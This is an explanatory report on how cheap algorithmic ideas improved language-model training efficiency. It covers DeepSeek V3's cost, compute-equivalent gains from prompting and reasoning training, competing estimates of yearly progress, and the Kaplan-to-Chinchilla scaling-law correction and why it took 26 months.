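A model can also look cheap simply because it is new. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in late January 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that V3 was no cheaper than one should have expected. He guessed that better methods and hardware cut the cost of training a model of given quality about fourfold each year. By the time of his essay, matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet should therefore have cost a quarter to a third as much as training the original. He also judged V3 to be weaker than Claude, and estimated that a model of V3's quality would have needed only about half of Claude's training budget.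 Multiplying four by two, he concluded that a cost eight times lower would be "totally normal". He gave Claude's training cost only as a few tens of millions of dollars.

Amodei had an interest in this conclusion, because Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and he was campaigning for stricter controls on chip sales to China. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* presents the essay mainly as an argument for those controls, which would look less useful if Chinese engineers could make up for missing chips with better methods. This is a reason to check his numbers, several of which nobody outside Anthropic can verify.

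His dates weaken the calculation slightly. He describes V3 as close to American models 7 to 10 months older, and a fourfold yearly decline lowers costs by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 over that time, not 4. The table shows how many times cheaper than Claude V3 should have been under different assumptions. The last column multiplies that ratio by V3's cost of $5.576 million. If Claude cost more than the amount shown, V3 was cheaper than the trend predicted.

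| Assumptions | Expected saving | Cost of Claude at which V3 is exactly on trend |
|---|---|---|
| Costs fall 4x a year, a full year's gap, V3 2x behind | 8x | $45 million |
| The same, with a gap of 7–10 months | 4.5–6.3x | $25–35 million |
| The same, but V3 as good as Claude | 2.2–3.2x | $13–18 million |
| Costs fall 1.68x a year, 7–10 months, V3 2x behind | 2.7–3.1x | $15–17 million |

The rate of 1.68 in the last row comes from a 2020 paper by Amodei's team. It leaves out hardware improvements, and he thinks progress has sped up a good deal since then. "A few tens of millions" presumably means at least $20 million, so V3 cost less than the trend predicted on the assumptions in the last two rows, and was about on trend on those in the second. Amodei also claims that V3 was probably not even on trend, but that would require a lower training cost for Claude or the more generous dates.

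Much depends on whether V3 was a factor of two behind. It was close to Claude on benchmarks, but Amodei says Claude was much better at practical programming. Epoch AI, which was not selling a competing model, estimated that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American laboratories in software efficiency. If costs fall fourfold a year, six months corresponds to a factor of two. This agrees with Amodei's general conclusion, although it also depends on a judgment of how good the models are.

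DeepSeek was far ahead of Meta. V3 used eleven times fewer GPU-hours than Llama 3.1 405B, and a fourfold yearly decline would explain only a factor of four even if a full year had passed between the two projects. Both comparisons can be right if the leading closed laboratories already trained much more efficiently than Meta but did not publish how. Patel and colleagues disagree in part. They believe DeepSeek had found improvements that the leading laboratories had not yet achieved, and they single out compressed attention, which they say many American developers noticed. By their account, large companies had missed at least one valuable idea for the roughly seven months between V2 and V3, even though DeepSeek had published it.

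Amodei also says that DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different" from that of American laboratories, but the available figures don't fit this very well. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024 alone, while Amodei himself values DeepSeek's whole reported stock of chips at around $1 billion. DeepSeek had much more money than the headlines implied, but its largest American competitor still had several times as much.

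### The market fall and the spending that followed

V3 drew little public attention at first. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason through problems. Epoch AI estimated that building R1 from V3 cost roughly another $1 million. On January 27, Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17%. The company lost $589 billion in market value, according to Channels TV's *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600bn In Value As Chinese AI Firm Jolts Shares* (2025), and the Nasdaq index fell by more than 3%. NBC DFW reported that no American company had ever lost so much value in a day, and that shares of the computer makers Dell and Super Micro and the software company Oracle each fell by at least 8.7%.

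*Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap as Chinese AI startup DeepSeek* (McKenna, 2025) connected the fall with doubts about America's lead in AI. Another worry was that efficient models would need fewer chips. The cost comparison behind the fall was unreliable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, and Amodei had given $100 million as the typical cost of a current model. Creative Strategies' *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3* points out that neither man had explained what his figure included, so investors may have been comparing the cost of DeepSeek's final training run with everything another company spent developing its model.

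The same confusion can make the demand for chips seem hard to explain. In *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the essay, one reader asked why investors expected such high revenue for Nvidia if good models cost only tens of millions of dollars to train. Final training runs account for a small part of chip use. If they take 9.6% of a company's research computing, as at OpenAI, cutting the computing they need by a factor of eleven frees less than 9% of the total. Applying the same methods to experiments and to serving customers would free much more, but a company would then buy fewer chips only if it was content with its current models.

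Amodei and SemiAnalysis both expected companies to put the savings into better models. If a method halves the cost of reaching a given quality, a developer can keep its budget and train a model it couldn't afford before. This is more profitable than spending less, as long as customers pay enough for the improvement. Within days of the market fall, Patel and colleagues saw early signs of this in the rising rental prices of Nvidia's chips.

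Spending has since risen, as they predicted. By Fitzgerald's count, the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft was on course to nearly triple between 2024 and 2026. Nobody can say how much of that increase was due to cheaper training, because the number of paying customers was also growing quickly.

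## What counts as high-impact: measuring gains in equivalent compute

This report covers only cheap ideas that brought large improvements, and improvements are hard to compare. One method may raise a score on a mathematics test by ten percentage points, while another lowers the training loss by 0.1. To compare them, researchers usually estimate how much more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same result with the old method.

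### The formula and a worked example

Suppose a developer trains one model with the old method and another with the new method, using the same compute C for each, and the second model performs better. Let C′ be the compute the old method would have needed to match it. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is

CEG = C′ / C.

A gain of 5 means that the old method would have needed five times as much compute.

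Researchers rarely train the larger model with the old method, since avoiding that expense is the whole attraction of the new one. They estimate C′ from a curve fitted to other runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, fitted such a curve to small Transformers:

L = 1.9 + a × C^(−0.094)

Here L is the loss, 1.9 is the assumed lowest achievable loss and a is a constant. Suppose a new method lowers the loss from 4.4 to 4.2 with no extra compute. The part of the loss that training can still remove falls from 2.5 to 2.3. To get the same reduction from compute alone, a developer would need

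C′ / C = (2.5 / 2.3)^(1/0.094) ≈ 2.4.

The loss fell by less than 5%, but the gain is 2.4 because the curve is flat. The flat curve also makes the gain sensitive to small errors in measuring the loss. If the new loss were really 4.25, the gain would be only 1.9.

### Gains from post-training and prompting

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) applied this measure to improvements developers make after pretraining. They used other researchers' published results and ran no experiments of their own. Most of the methods had gains above 5, and some above 20.

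Many of these figures are lower bounds. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge. GPT-3's training had taken about 20 times as much compute, so the gain on those tests was more than 20-fold.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of inference |
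|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10x |
| Showing the model a few solved examples | Over 26 on one set of language tests, less on others | None | 5–50x |
| Toolformer | Over 20 on three kinds of question | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| A second model picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200x |
| InstructGPT, trained on human examples and preferences | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.31% | Unchanged |

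The figure for InstructGPT shows how the measure can mislead. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, so a larger base model is only slightly better at following instructions. The old method would need an enormous C′ to catch up on that one skill. If the old method's performance levels off below the new method's, C′ doesn't exist and the gain is infinite. A gain in the thousands on a single test may mean only that pretraining was poorly suited to the skill being tested.

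The costs also include only the compute needed to apply an existing method, much as DeepSeek's $5.576 million covered only the final training run. Davidson and colleagues did not estimate labor or other development costs. They have little confidence in any single estimate of a gain but think the estimates together give a fair idea of what such methods achieve.

### Reasoning models and the bill for longer answers

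In 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 how much extra pretraining GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, would have needed to perform as well as o1.

The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the training compute and test scores of OpenAI's earlier models. They then used the curve to find the compute that matched o1's score, and divided it by the compute for GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of doctorate-level science questions, the gain was about ninefold.

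An S-shaped curve is needed because scores cannot exceed 100%. On the usual version, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a fixed factor. If that factor is three, a rise from 50% to 75%, which takes the odds from 1 to 3, counts as a tenfold gain in compute. So does a rise from 75% to 90%, which takes the odds from 3 to 9. Near the top of the scale, a difference of a few points can greatly change the compute estimate.

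Epoch AI repeated the calculation with two mathematics tests, other OpenAI models and Anthropic's Claude. The results for Claude ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10, and those for OpenAI's models were broadly similar. The gain also depends on the subject, and was essentially absent on about a tenth of the tests for which Epoch AI had suitable pairs of models.

Epoch AI describes parts of its method as suspicious. The data are sparse, and some models may have seen the test questions in training. The companies have not confirmed which reasoning model came from which base model, so the pairs are partly guesses. The curve also mixes the effect of compute with other improvements from the same years, which probably makes reasoning training look less valuable than it was.

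Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, has a more basic objection, which is that a compute-equivalent gain counts only training compute, while much of a reasoning model's advantage comes from writing far more text for each answer. In one early case he examined, the reasoning model used about 30 times as many tokens. He estimates that the extra training costs about 1% as much as the original training. A developer pays for that training once, but for the longer answers every time somebody asks a question.

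Epoch AI's figures partly support him. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking turned on, and the researchers attributed roughly half the gain to training and half to longer thinking. Since gains multiply, splitting a tenfold gain equally gives each part a factor of about 3.2.

A reasoning model should be compared with the larger model that the developer would otherwise have trained, which would also have cost more to run. If the developer used ten times the training compute and increased parameters and data in equal proportion, the larger model would have about 3.2 times as many parameters, and each token would cost about 3.2 times as much. A reasoning model that writes 10 to 20 times as many tokens would then cost about three to six times as much to use as the larger model. In return, the developer avoids 90% of the larger model's training cost. This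 is a very good trade for a company that wants to answer a few thousand very hard questions, but a much weaker one for a company with hundreds of millions of users. Ord's objection is therefore a reason to put a lower commercial value on the gain, but the discovery was still cheap. The objection applies equally to chain-of-thought prompting, which Davidson and colleagues estimate makes inference about ten times as expensive.

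### Gains that grow with the size of the training run

So far each gain has been a single number, but the same idea may give a much larger gain in a large training run than in a small one. Gundlach and colleagues therefore define the gain as a function f(C). If the old method uses compute C, the new method reaches the same performance with C / f(C).

Their main example is the change from LSTMs to Transformers. An LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design for language models before 2017, reads text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary. A Transformer can look back at all earlier tokens through attention. The researchers trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 11.2 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million on the same kind of web text, and put equal effort into tuning both.

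In the first version of the paper, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at a loss of 5.3 and 26 times as efficient at a loss of 4.4. Epoch AI places these results at about 10¹⁵ and 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A revised version changes the figures to 7.9 and 29 times. In both versions, the Transformer's advantage roughly quadrupled as compute rose about thirtyfold.

What would the advantage be at 10²³ FLOP, close to the scale of GPT-3? The simplest assumption is that the gain keeps growing at the same rate:

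f(C) = f(10¹⁵) × (C / 10¹⁵)^k

The two measurements determine k. With the first version's figures, k = log(26 / 6.3) / log(30) ≈ 0.42. The table shows how much the answer depends on small differences in the measurements.

| Gain at 10¹⁵ and 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | k | Extrapolated gain at 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3 and 26 (first version) | 0.42 | 14,000 |
| 7.9 and 29 (revised version) | 0.38 | 9,000 |
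| 7.9 and 23.2 (second figure 20% lower) | 0.32 | 2,700 |
| 7.9 and 34.8 (second figure 20% higher) | 0.44 | 24,000 |

An error of 20% in one measurement changes the result by a factor of about three. If the advantage stopped growing at 10¹⁷ FLOP, it would stay at about 46. Gundlach and colleagues fitted their curves to many training runs, so their slope is more reliable than one drawn through two points. But according to Epoch AI, none of their LSTM runs reached 10¹⁷ FLOP, so they extrapolated across at least a millionfold increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better settings for large LSTMs might exist, since researchers needed years to find good ones for Transformers. Their extrapolation gives the Transformer an advantage of 91 in 2017, while one earlier study gave 60 and another gave 20 to 50, which suggests that their figures for large runs may be too high.

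Taken at face value, the extrapolation changes the history of the field. An earlier study at Epoch AI, by Ho and colleagues (2024), had estimated that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In their first version, Gundlach and colleagues account for about 6,930 of this, at the 1.3 × 10²² FLOP they take as the frontier in 2023:

- 725 from replacing LSTMs with Transformers
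- 3.7 from correcting the balance of model size and training data, as Hoffmann and colleagues had done with Chinchilla
- 2.6 from everything else they considered

The three numbers multiply to roughly the total. On a logarithmic scale, which suits quantities that multiply, the first two changes make up 89% of the total, or 88% in the revised version. Both gains depend on the scale of compute. The gain from correcting size and data rises from a factor of 3.7 in 2023 to nearly 10 at the 2 × 10²³ FLOP assumed for 2025, although the correction itself did not improve.

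Measured progress can therefore continue after discovery has stopped. If a developer trains the same kind of Transformer every year with a larger budget, its efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year on these estimates, while its advantage over an older Transformer doesn't grow at all. Reports of a rate of progress need to state the baseline and the scale.

Laboratories may also have found some ideas late, through no fault of their own, because the gains depend on scale. They test ideas on small models, where an idea that gives a hundredfold gain in equivalent compute at larger scale may give only a sixfold gain, or may even do harm. Finding out which ideas improve with scale requires larger runs, so finding a simple idea costs more than its simplicity suggests.

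### Why separate gains do not multiply

If one paper reports a gain of 2 and another a gain of 3, the two methods together may not give a gain of 6. Gundlach and colleagues tested whether gains multiply this way by building a "retro" Transformer with older versions of four components: the activation function (a step inside each layer), the method of marking word order, the step that keeps numbers in a stable range, and the schedule for reducing the size of training updates.

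The separately measured gains from the components multiplied to about 3.5, but the modern model as a whole was only 1.33 times as efficient as the retro one. For the entire change from an LSTM to a modern Transformer, the revised paper reports a 7.9-fold gain in efficiency, while the separate gains multiply to 21.7.

This is probably because the parts of a design suit one another. An old component works worse in a modern model than alongside other old components, so testing it there overstates the benefit of the new component it replaces. Some gains overlap more directly, because two methods may fix the same weakness, leaving little for the second to fix.

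Combinations can also do better than expected. Adam, which sets the size of each parameter update, helps Transformers a good deal, but most of the best LSTMs used other methods. Davidson and colleagues note that chain-of-thought prompting usually helps larger models more.

Results from different papers are even harder to combine, because they use different tests, models and starting points. Multiplying only four of the lower bounds from Davidson and colleagues (26 for solved examples, 9 for chain of thought, 26 for picking the best answer and 130 for InstructGPT on certain language tests) gives about 790,000, which does not describe any real model. Gundlach and colleagues found that researchers who propose a method tend to report larger gains for it than later comparisons show.

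Their measurements suggest that a gain of 3 or more, at the scale leading developers were using, is a reasonable cutoff for calling a single idea high-impact. Such a gain cuts the compute needed for a given quality by at least two thirds. It is also well above ordinary progress, since most of the smaller changes bring a gain below 1.5 and the best of them come close to 2. The correction to size and data meets the cutoff, narrowly in 2023 and easily by 2025. Chain-of-thought prompting and reasoning training meet it on many tests, provided the extra inference is affordable. For post-training methods, the gain should appear on several kinds of test, because of cases like InstructGPT's gain of 3,900.

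The cutoff excludes some useful ideas. FlashAttention, a faster way to carry out the attention calculation, saves time and energy without reducing the number of operations, so its gain is 1 by this measure. A method that makes training simpler or more stable may also have a gain close to 1 and still save a developer months of work.

### The dispute over the total

Published estimates of the combined gain from all these improvements range from about 30% a year to well over tenfold, and much of the difference comes from what each researcher includes.

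In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes gives one of the lowest estimates, a less than 10-fold gain in equivalent compute since 2018 from improvements to the core learning method after the Transformer. He allows a factor of up to 3 for mixtures of experts, less than 1.5 for five smaller changes combined that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and 2 for tricks they did not examine. These multiply to about 9, or roughly 30% a year.

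Byrnes checks this against nanochat, a small recent model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, and training nanochat costs $73, nearly 600 times less. He suggests that cheaper hardware could explain a factor of 6, better learning methods 5, better use of the hardware 2.5 and better training data 8. He chose these guesses to fit the total, so they show only that a 600-fold saving could include just a fivefold gain from better learning methods, the kind of gain he is counting.

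One commenter, using a reply drafted largely by an AI model, argued that published data on open models contradict Byrnes. The commenter listed many methods in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, and claimed that one of them, an optimizer called Muon, brings a gain of about 2 by itself. A member of Gundlach's team answered that these methods matter but fall outside the paper, which covers 2012 to 2023. Byrnes raised his estimate, which had been 3 to 5, partly in response to such comments.

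The commenter's other example was DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021. Gopher used about a tenth of the compute of two model families from 2023 to reach the same score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Byrnes pointed out that Gopher's training data included about 20 times as much text from books. The comparison can't measure progress over time, because the older model was more efficient, but it suggests that one laboratory can be ten times as efficient as others for years, whether through data or unpublished methods.

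At the high end, Epoch AI guesses that the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls about tenfold each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. This estimate includes gains from better data and post-training. Over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a tenfold yearly gain comes to about a million, more than the models' differences in design can plausibly explain. Epoch AI thinks better data and scale-dependent gains account for much of the rest, but is not sure they are enough to explain it fully. The earlier study by Ho and colleagues estimated about threefold a year, and even that may be too high. It assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, and correcting that assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower.

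The highest of these estimates comes from Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He measured catch-up progress. For each of several test scores, he looked for the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and calculated how fast that minimum fell. Epoch AI lists his median result as 16-fold a year and his overall guess as 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 200. At one score the method gave 30,000-fold a year, a sign that each trend is based on very few models.

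Catch-up progress includes distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a stronger model's outputs. The small model's training compute doesn't include the compute someone else used to train the stronger one. Distillation can therefore greatly reduce the training compute needed to reproduce an existing ability without helping anyone build a model better than the best one available.

| Estimate | Amount | What it covers |
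|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3x a year | Pretraining, 2012–2023 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.23x a year | Training efficiency compared with an LSTM, at the largest scale of each year, 2012–2023 |
| Byrnes | Under 10x in total since 2018, about 1.3x a year | Core learning method, without the Transformer or the correction to size and data |
| Epoch AI | 10x a year (2x to 50x) | All training, including data and post-training |
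| Scher | 20x a year (2x to 200x) | Catching up with an existing score, including distillation |

Byrnes and Epoch AI could both be right only if better data, post-training and growing scale supplied another factor of seven or eight every year, and nobody has measured whether they do. Developers publish little about the compute they use in post-training, so the total is most uncertain at that stage, where cheap ideas are easiest to test.

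## Compute-optimal training: correcting the balance of model size and data

The formula C ≈ 6ND does not determine how to divide a compute budget between parameters and training text. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule for this in January 2020, which influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. In March 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that the rule made large models much too large for the amount of text they were trained on. The correction came 26 months after the original rule, although it only required changing the number of parameters and the amount of text, with no new hardware or network design.

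### The allocation problem

Hoffmann and colleagues describe the loss of a trained model with the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the lowest achievable loss. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The constants A, B, α and β come from experiments.

With the compute fixed, a model that is 1% larger has to train on about 1% less text. The size penalty falls by about α percent of its value, and the data penalty rises by about β percent of its value. At the best split the two changes cancel:

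α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Substituting D = C/(6N) and solving for N gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

If α and β are equal, both powers are one half, and a developer should increase model size and data in the same proportion. If β is larger, the penalty for limited data falls quickly as text is added, so more of any new compute should go into a larger model.

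*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) provides the best available estimates of the constants: E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. For Chinchilla's training compute of 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, these give an optimum of 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, close to the 70 billion and 1.4 trillion that DeepMind used.

### Two answers

Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is the training compute, while the amount of training text grows as C^0.27. They concluded that "big models may be more important than big data".

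Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the same power in three ways. First, they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes on each, and found the size with the lowest loss for each budget. Third, they fitted the formula above to the results of both experiments. The three estimates were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so size and data should grow about equally.

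For a tenfold increase in compute, the old rule multiplies the parameters by 5.4 and the tokens by 1.9, while the new one multiplies both by 3.2. At about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, both rules give a model of a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, so their advice was about right for the largest models they had tested, but it went wrong as developers extrapolated to larger ones.

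| Compute (FLOP) | Old rule: parameters, tokens | New rule: parameters, tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 1 billion, 20 billion | 1 billion, 20 billion |
| 1.2 × 10²¹ | 5.4 billion, 37 billion | 3.2 billion, 63 billion |
| 1.2 × 10²² | 29 billion, 69 billion | 10 billion, 200 billion |
| 1.2 × 10²³ | 155 billion, 129 billion | 32 billion, 630 billion |

Hoffmann and colleagues compared the two rules directly by training two models with 10²¹ FLOP each. One had 4.74 billion parameters, close to the old rule's recommendation, and the other had 2.80 billion, close to their own rule's. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

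### Gopher and Chinchilla

DeepMind tested this at large scale by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as its earlier model Gopher. Gopher had four times as many parameters (280 billion) and had trained on about a fifth as much text (300 billion tokens). With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, Gopher's size penalty is 0.050 and its data penalty is 0.132, so it had too little text for its size. Chinchilla's penalties are nearly equal, at 0.081 and 0.075, and their sum is about 14% lower than Gopher's.

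That is a drop of only 0.026 in the loss, but the test scores changed much more.

| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, academic and professional subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench, average of 62 varied tasks | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h, high-school reading comprehension | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| Natural Questions, factual questions after five examples | 24.5% | 31.5% |
| HellaSwag, everyday reasoning | 79.2% | 80.8% |
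| PIQA, physical common sense | 81.8% | 81.8% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic. Its average score also beat the score a group of forecasters had predicted for the best model in June 2023, more than a year later. Because Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size, it was also cheaper to run.

Some of this improvement had other causes. DeepMind also changed the optimizer (the procedure that turns errors into parameter updates), stored the parameters at higher precision during training, and changed the tokenizer and the mix of text. In a test on a 680-million-parameter model, the optimizer and precision changes clearly helped on their own. Chinchilla was also trained on far more text, which made it more likely that its training data included test material. The comparison at 10²¹ FLOP is cleaner,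 though much smaller, and it also favors the new rule.

### What the search cost

Hoffmann and colleagues did not publish the total compute for the more than 400 models they trained, but the nine fixed budgets allow a rough estimate. If the budgets were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, the average was about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Four hundred runs of that size would total about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 40% of Chinchilla's compute. The true total could easily be half or double that, because the other series of runs may have had a different average.

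At the price assumed earlier for GPT-3, the 400 runs would have cost about $3.5 million and Chinchilla another $8 million. That was cheap for DeepMind's owner, Google, but far beyond a university group's budget.

### Where the old rule went wrong

Two later studies used small experiments to find the causes of the error. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) recreated the old setup with models of 5 to 901 million parameters, then corrected one feature after another. Before making any corrections, they measured a power of 0.84. Kaplan and colleagues had originally measured 0.88, and got 0.73 only after adjusting for the number of tokens in each update.

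| Change, each added to the ones above unless noted | Power of C for model size |
|---|---|
| Old setup | 0.84 |
| Count the computation in the last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.60 |
| Match the decay of the learning rate to the length of the run | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, with no decay | 0.50 |

Kaplan and colleagues left out the computation in the last layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. This hardly matters in a large model, but in the smallest ones the layer accounts for most of the computation, so leaving it out understated their compute by about 90%. Tiny models therefore looked more compute-efficient than they were, which made the best model size seem to start lower and rise faster with compute.

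Training begins with a warmup, during which the learning rate (the size of each parameter update) rises gradually from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues used a warmup of 3,000 updates, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. A small model with a small budget should have finished training before the warmup ended. It needed extra text to complete the warmup, so small models appeared to need a lot of data and larger ones relatively little.

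Hoffmann and colleagues had instead attributed the error to the learning rate schedule. After warmup, developers normally lower the learning rate toward the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for all their runs, so a loss measured partway through came from a model whose learning rate was still high. A high learning rate does raise the loss, but when Porian and colleagues gave every run its own schedule, the power moved only from 0.60 to 0.57, and they later reached 0.50 without any learning rate decay. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives a version of the older explanation, attributing the error to measurements from early in training.

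Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, explained most of the discrepancy with almost no computing. They noticed that Kaplan and colleagues had not counted embedding parameters, which represent the vocabulary, and worked out how this omission affects small models. By their formula, when a model's other parameters grow tenfold, from 1 million to 10 million, its total grows only 3.5-fold, from 5.7 million to 20 million. When Pearce and Song applied the Chinchilla study's loss formula to the range of model sizes Kaplan and colleagues had used, and left out embedding parameters, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78.

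Pearce and Song then checked this by training five models of less than 5 million parameters. Counting all parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out the embeddings gave 0.74. Including the four learning rates they tried, the runs needed about 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly an hour's work for a chip that sustains 30 trillion operations per second. They did not identify the long warmup, which may be why they attribute more of the discrepancy to the counting error. They explain the adjusted exponent of 0.73, while Porian and colleagues also explain the original 0.88.

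### A fault in the correction

The Chinchilla study also contained a mistake. Besiroglu and colleagues did not have the data to repeat its third method, so they recovered 245 training runs from the position and color of the dots in one of its figures. The published formula did not fit these points. It implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had trained Chinchilla with 20. The stated margin of error was also so narrow that justifying it would have required about 600,000 training runs.

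One of the study's lead authors confirmed that the main cause was the fitting program averaging the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. This made the numbers so small that the program stopped before reaching the best fit. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the published text made the fit even worse. With both problems fixed, the third method also gives about 20 tokens per parameter, so the correction strengthens the study's main result.

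The disagreement was visible from the start, when the first method gave an optimal size of 67 billion parameters for Gopher's compute and the third gave 40 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues noted that the third method gave smaller sizes and attributed this to curvature in the data. No one published the real reason until 25 months later.

### Why it took 26 months

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes says the correction was delayed because the error had little effect at first and was expensive to expose. Alternatively, people may have trusted a well-known result that nobody checked properly.

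The loss formula lets us test the first part of his explanation. The table shows how much of the compute for each of three large models could have been saved, without raising the loss, by a better split between model size and data. Every estimate uses the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues and the GPT-3 price.

| Model | Parameters, tokens | Compute wasted | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion, 300 billion | about 40% | $1.7 million |
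| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion, 300 billion | about 50% | $3.5 million |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (January 2022) | 530 billion, 270 billion | about 65% | $8 million |

For models of around a billion parameters, the old rule wasted almost no compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a higher gain from the correction for large runs, but they too find little difference in the range Kaplan and colleagues tested. They also caution that nobody knows which rule many developers followed. Gopher, for example, was smaller than it would have been under the old rule.

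In 2020, a search on DeepMind's scale for the best balance of model size and data would have cost OpenAI more than it saved on GPT-3. But by 2021 several companies were training models of GPT-3's size, and the savings from one or two training runs would have covered the cost of a search, even without counting the savings from serving a smaller model.

The second part of his explanation is weaker. Porian and colleagues used 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP for their final experiment and 2.0 × 10²⁰ to tune its settings, which together would cost about $5,000 at the GPT-3 price. This was roughly the scale of the original study, so OpenAI could have done the same work in 2020. But Porian and colleagues knew that there was an error and what the right answer should look like. A researcher in 2020 would have had to try many other possible faults, or might have stopped at 0.71 and taken it as confirmation of the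 published 0.73. Even if the search had cost a hundred times as much, it would have been worth the $500,000 to any company about to build a model like Gopher.

There was also reason to doubt the scaling laws, because Kaplan and colleagues had themselves pointed out that their equations contradicted one another at very large scale. Under their rule for allocating compute, the amount of training text grew too slowly to support the improvement they predicted. They estimated that the equations would break down at about 10¹² parameters and 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. That is almost exactly the amount of compute later used to train Megatron-Turing NLG. They suggested that models of that scale might already have learned everything reliable that text has to offer.

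Later in 2020, Henighan and colleagues measured scaling on several other kinds of data and got powers close to 0.73, which misleadingly appeared to support the earlier result. According to Porian and colleagues, that study used the same long warmup and left the same compute out of its count, so it repeated the original error.

Byrnes's explanation therefore applies to most of 2020, when the mistake did little harm. Misplaced trust better explains 2021 and early 2022, when the correction qualified as an unexploited gain. The 26 months are measured between publication dates, so the true lag may have been shorter.

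### Training past the ratio

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the recommended balance of model size and training data holds up under sizable changes to the underlying data. The figure of 20 tokens per parameter is less universal. Porian and colleagues cite one group that found a higher ratio best for its models, and DeepSeek found that cleaner text favors larger models and so a lower ratio.

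Developers of widely used models now deliberately train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* lists 143 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's first Llama model, 286 for its successor, and 1,875 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The rule of 20 minimizes the loss for a fixed training budget, which excludes the cost of serving users. Sardana and Frankle, whose work Porian and colleagues summarize, added that expected cost to the budget and found that the best model becomes smaller.

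The formula shows roughly why. Llama 3 8B trained on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. A model sized to minimize training compute would reach the same loss with about 34 billion parameters, 650 billion tokens and 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Meta used over five times as much training compute as it needed for that loss. In return, each token that the model reads or writes for a user takes 16 billion operations instead of 68 billion. After about 11 trillion of these tokens, the savings make up for the extra training compute.

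This break-even point is only a rough guide. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the reconstructed Chinchilla runs behind these constants as close to the optimal balance, so the formula can't be relied on at nearly a hundred times that ratio. *Skaling* (2026) offers a replacement that lets the size and data penalties interact, as they did in the formula of Kaplan and colleagues. On one large collection of training runs, it more than halved the error in predicting the loss of models trained on more text than the models used to fit it.

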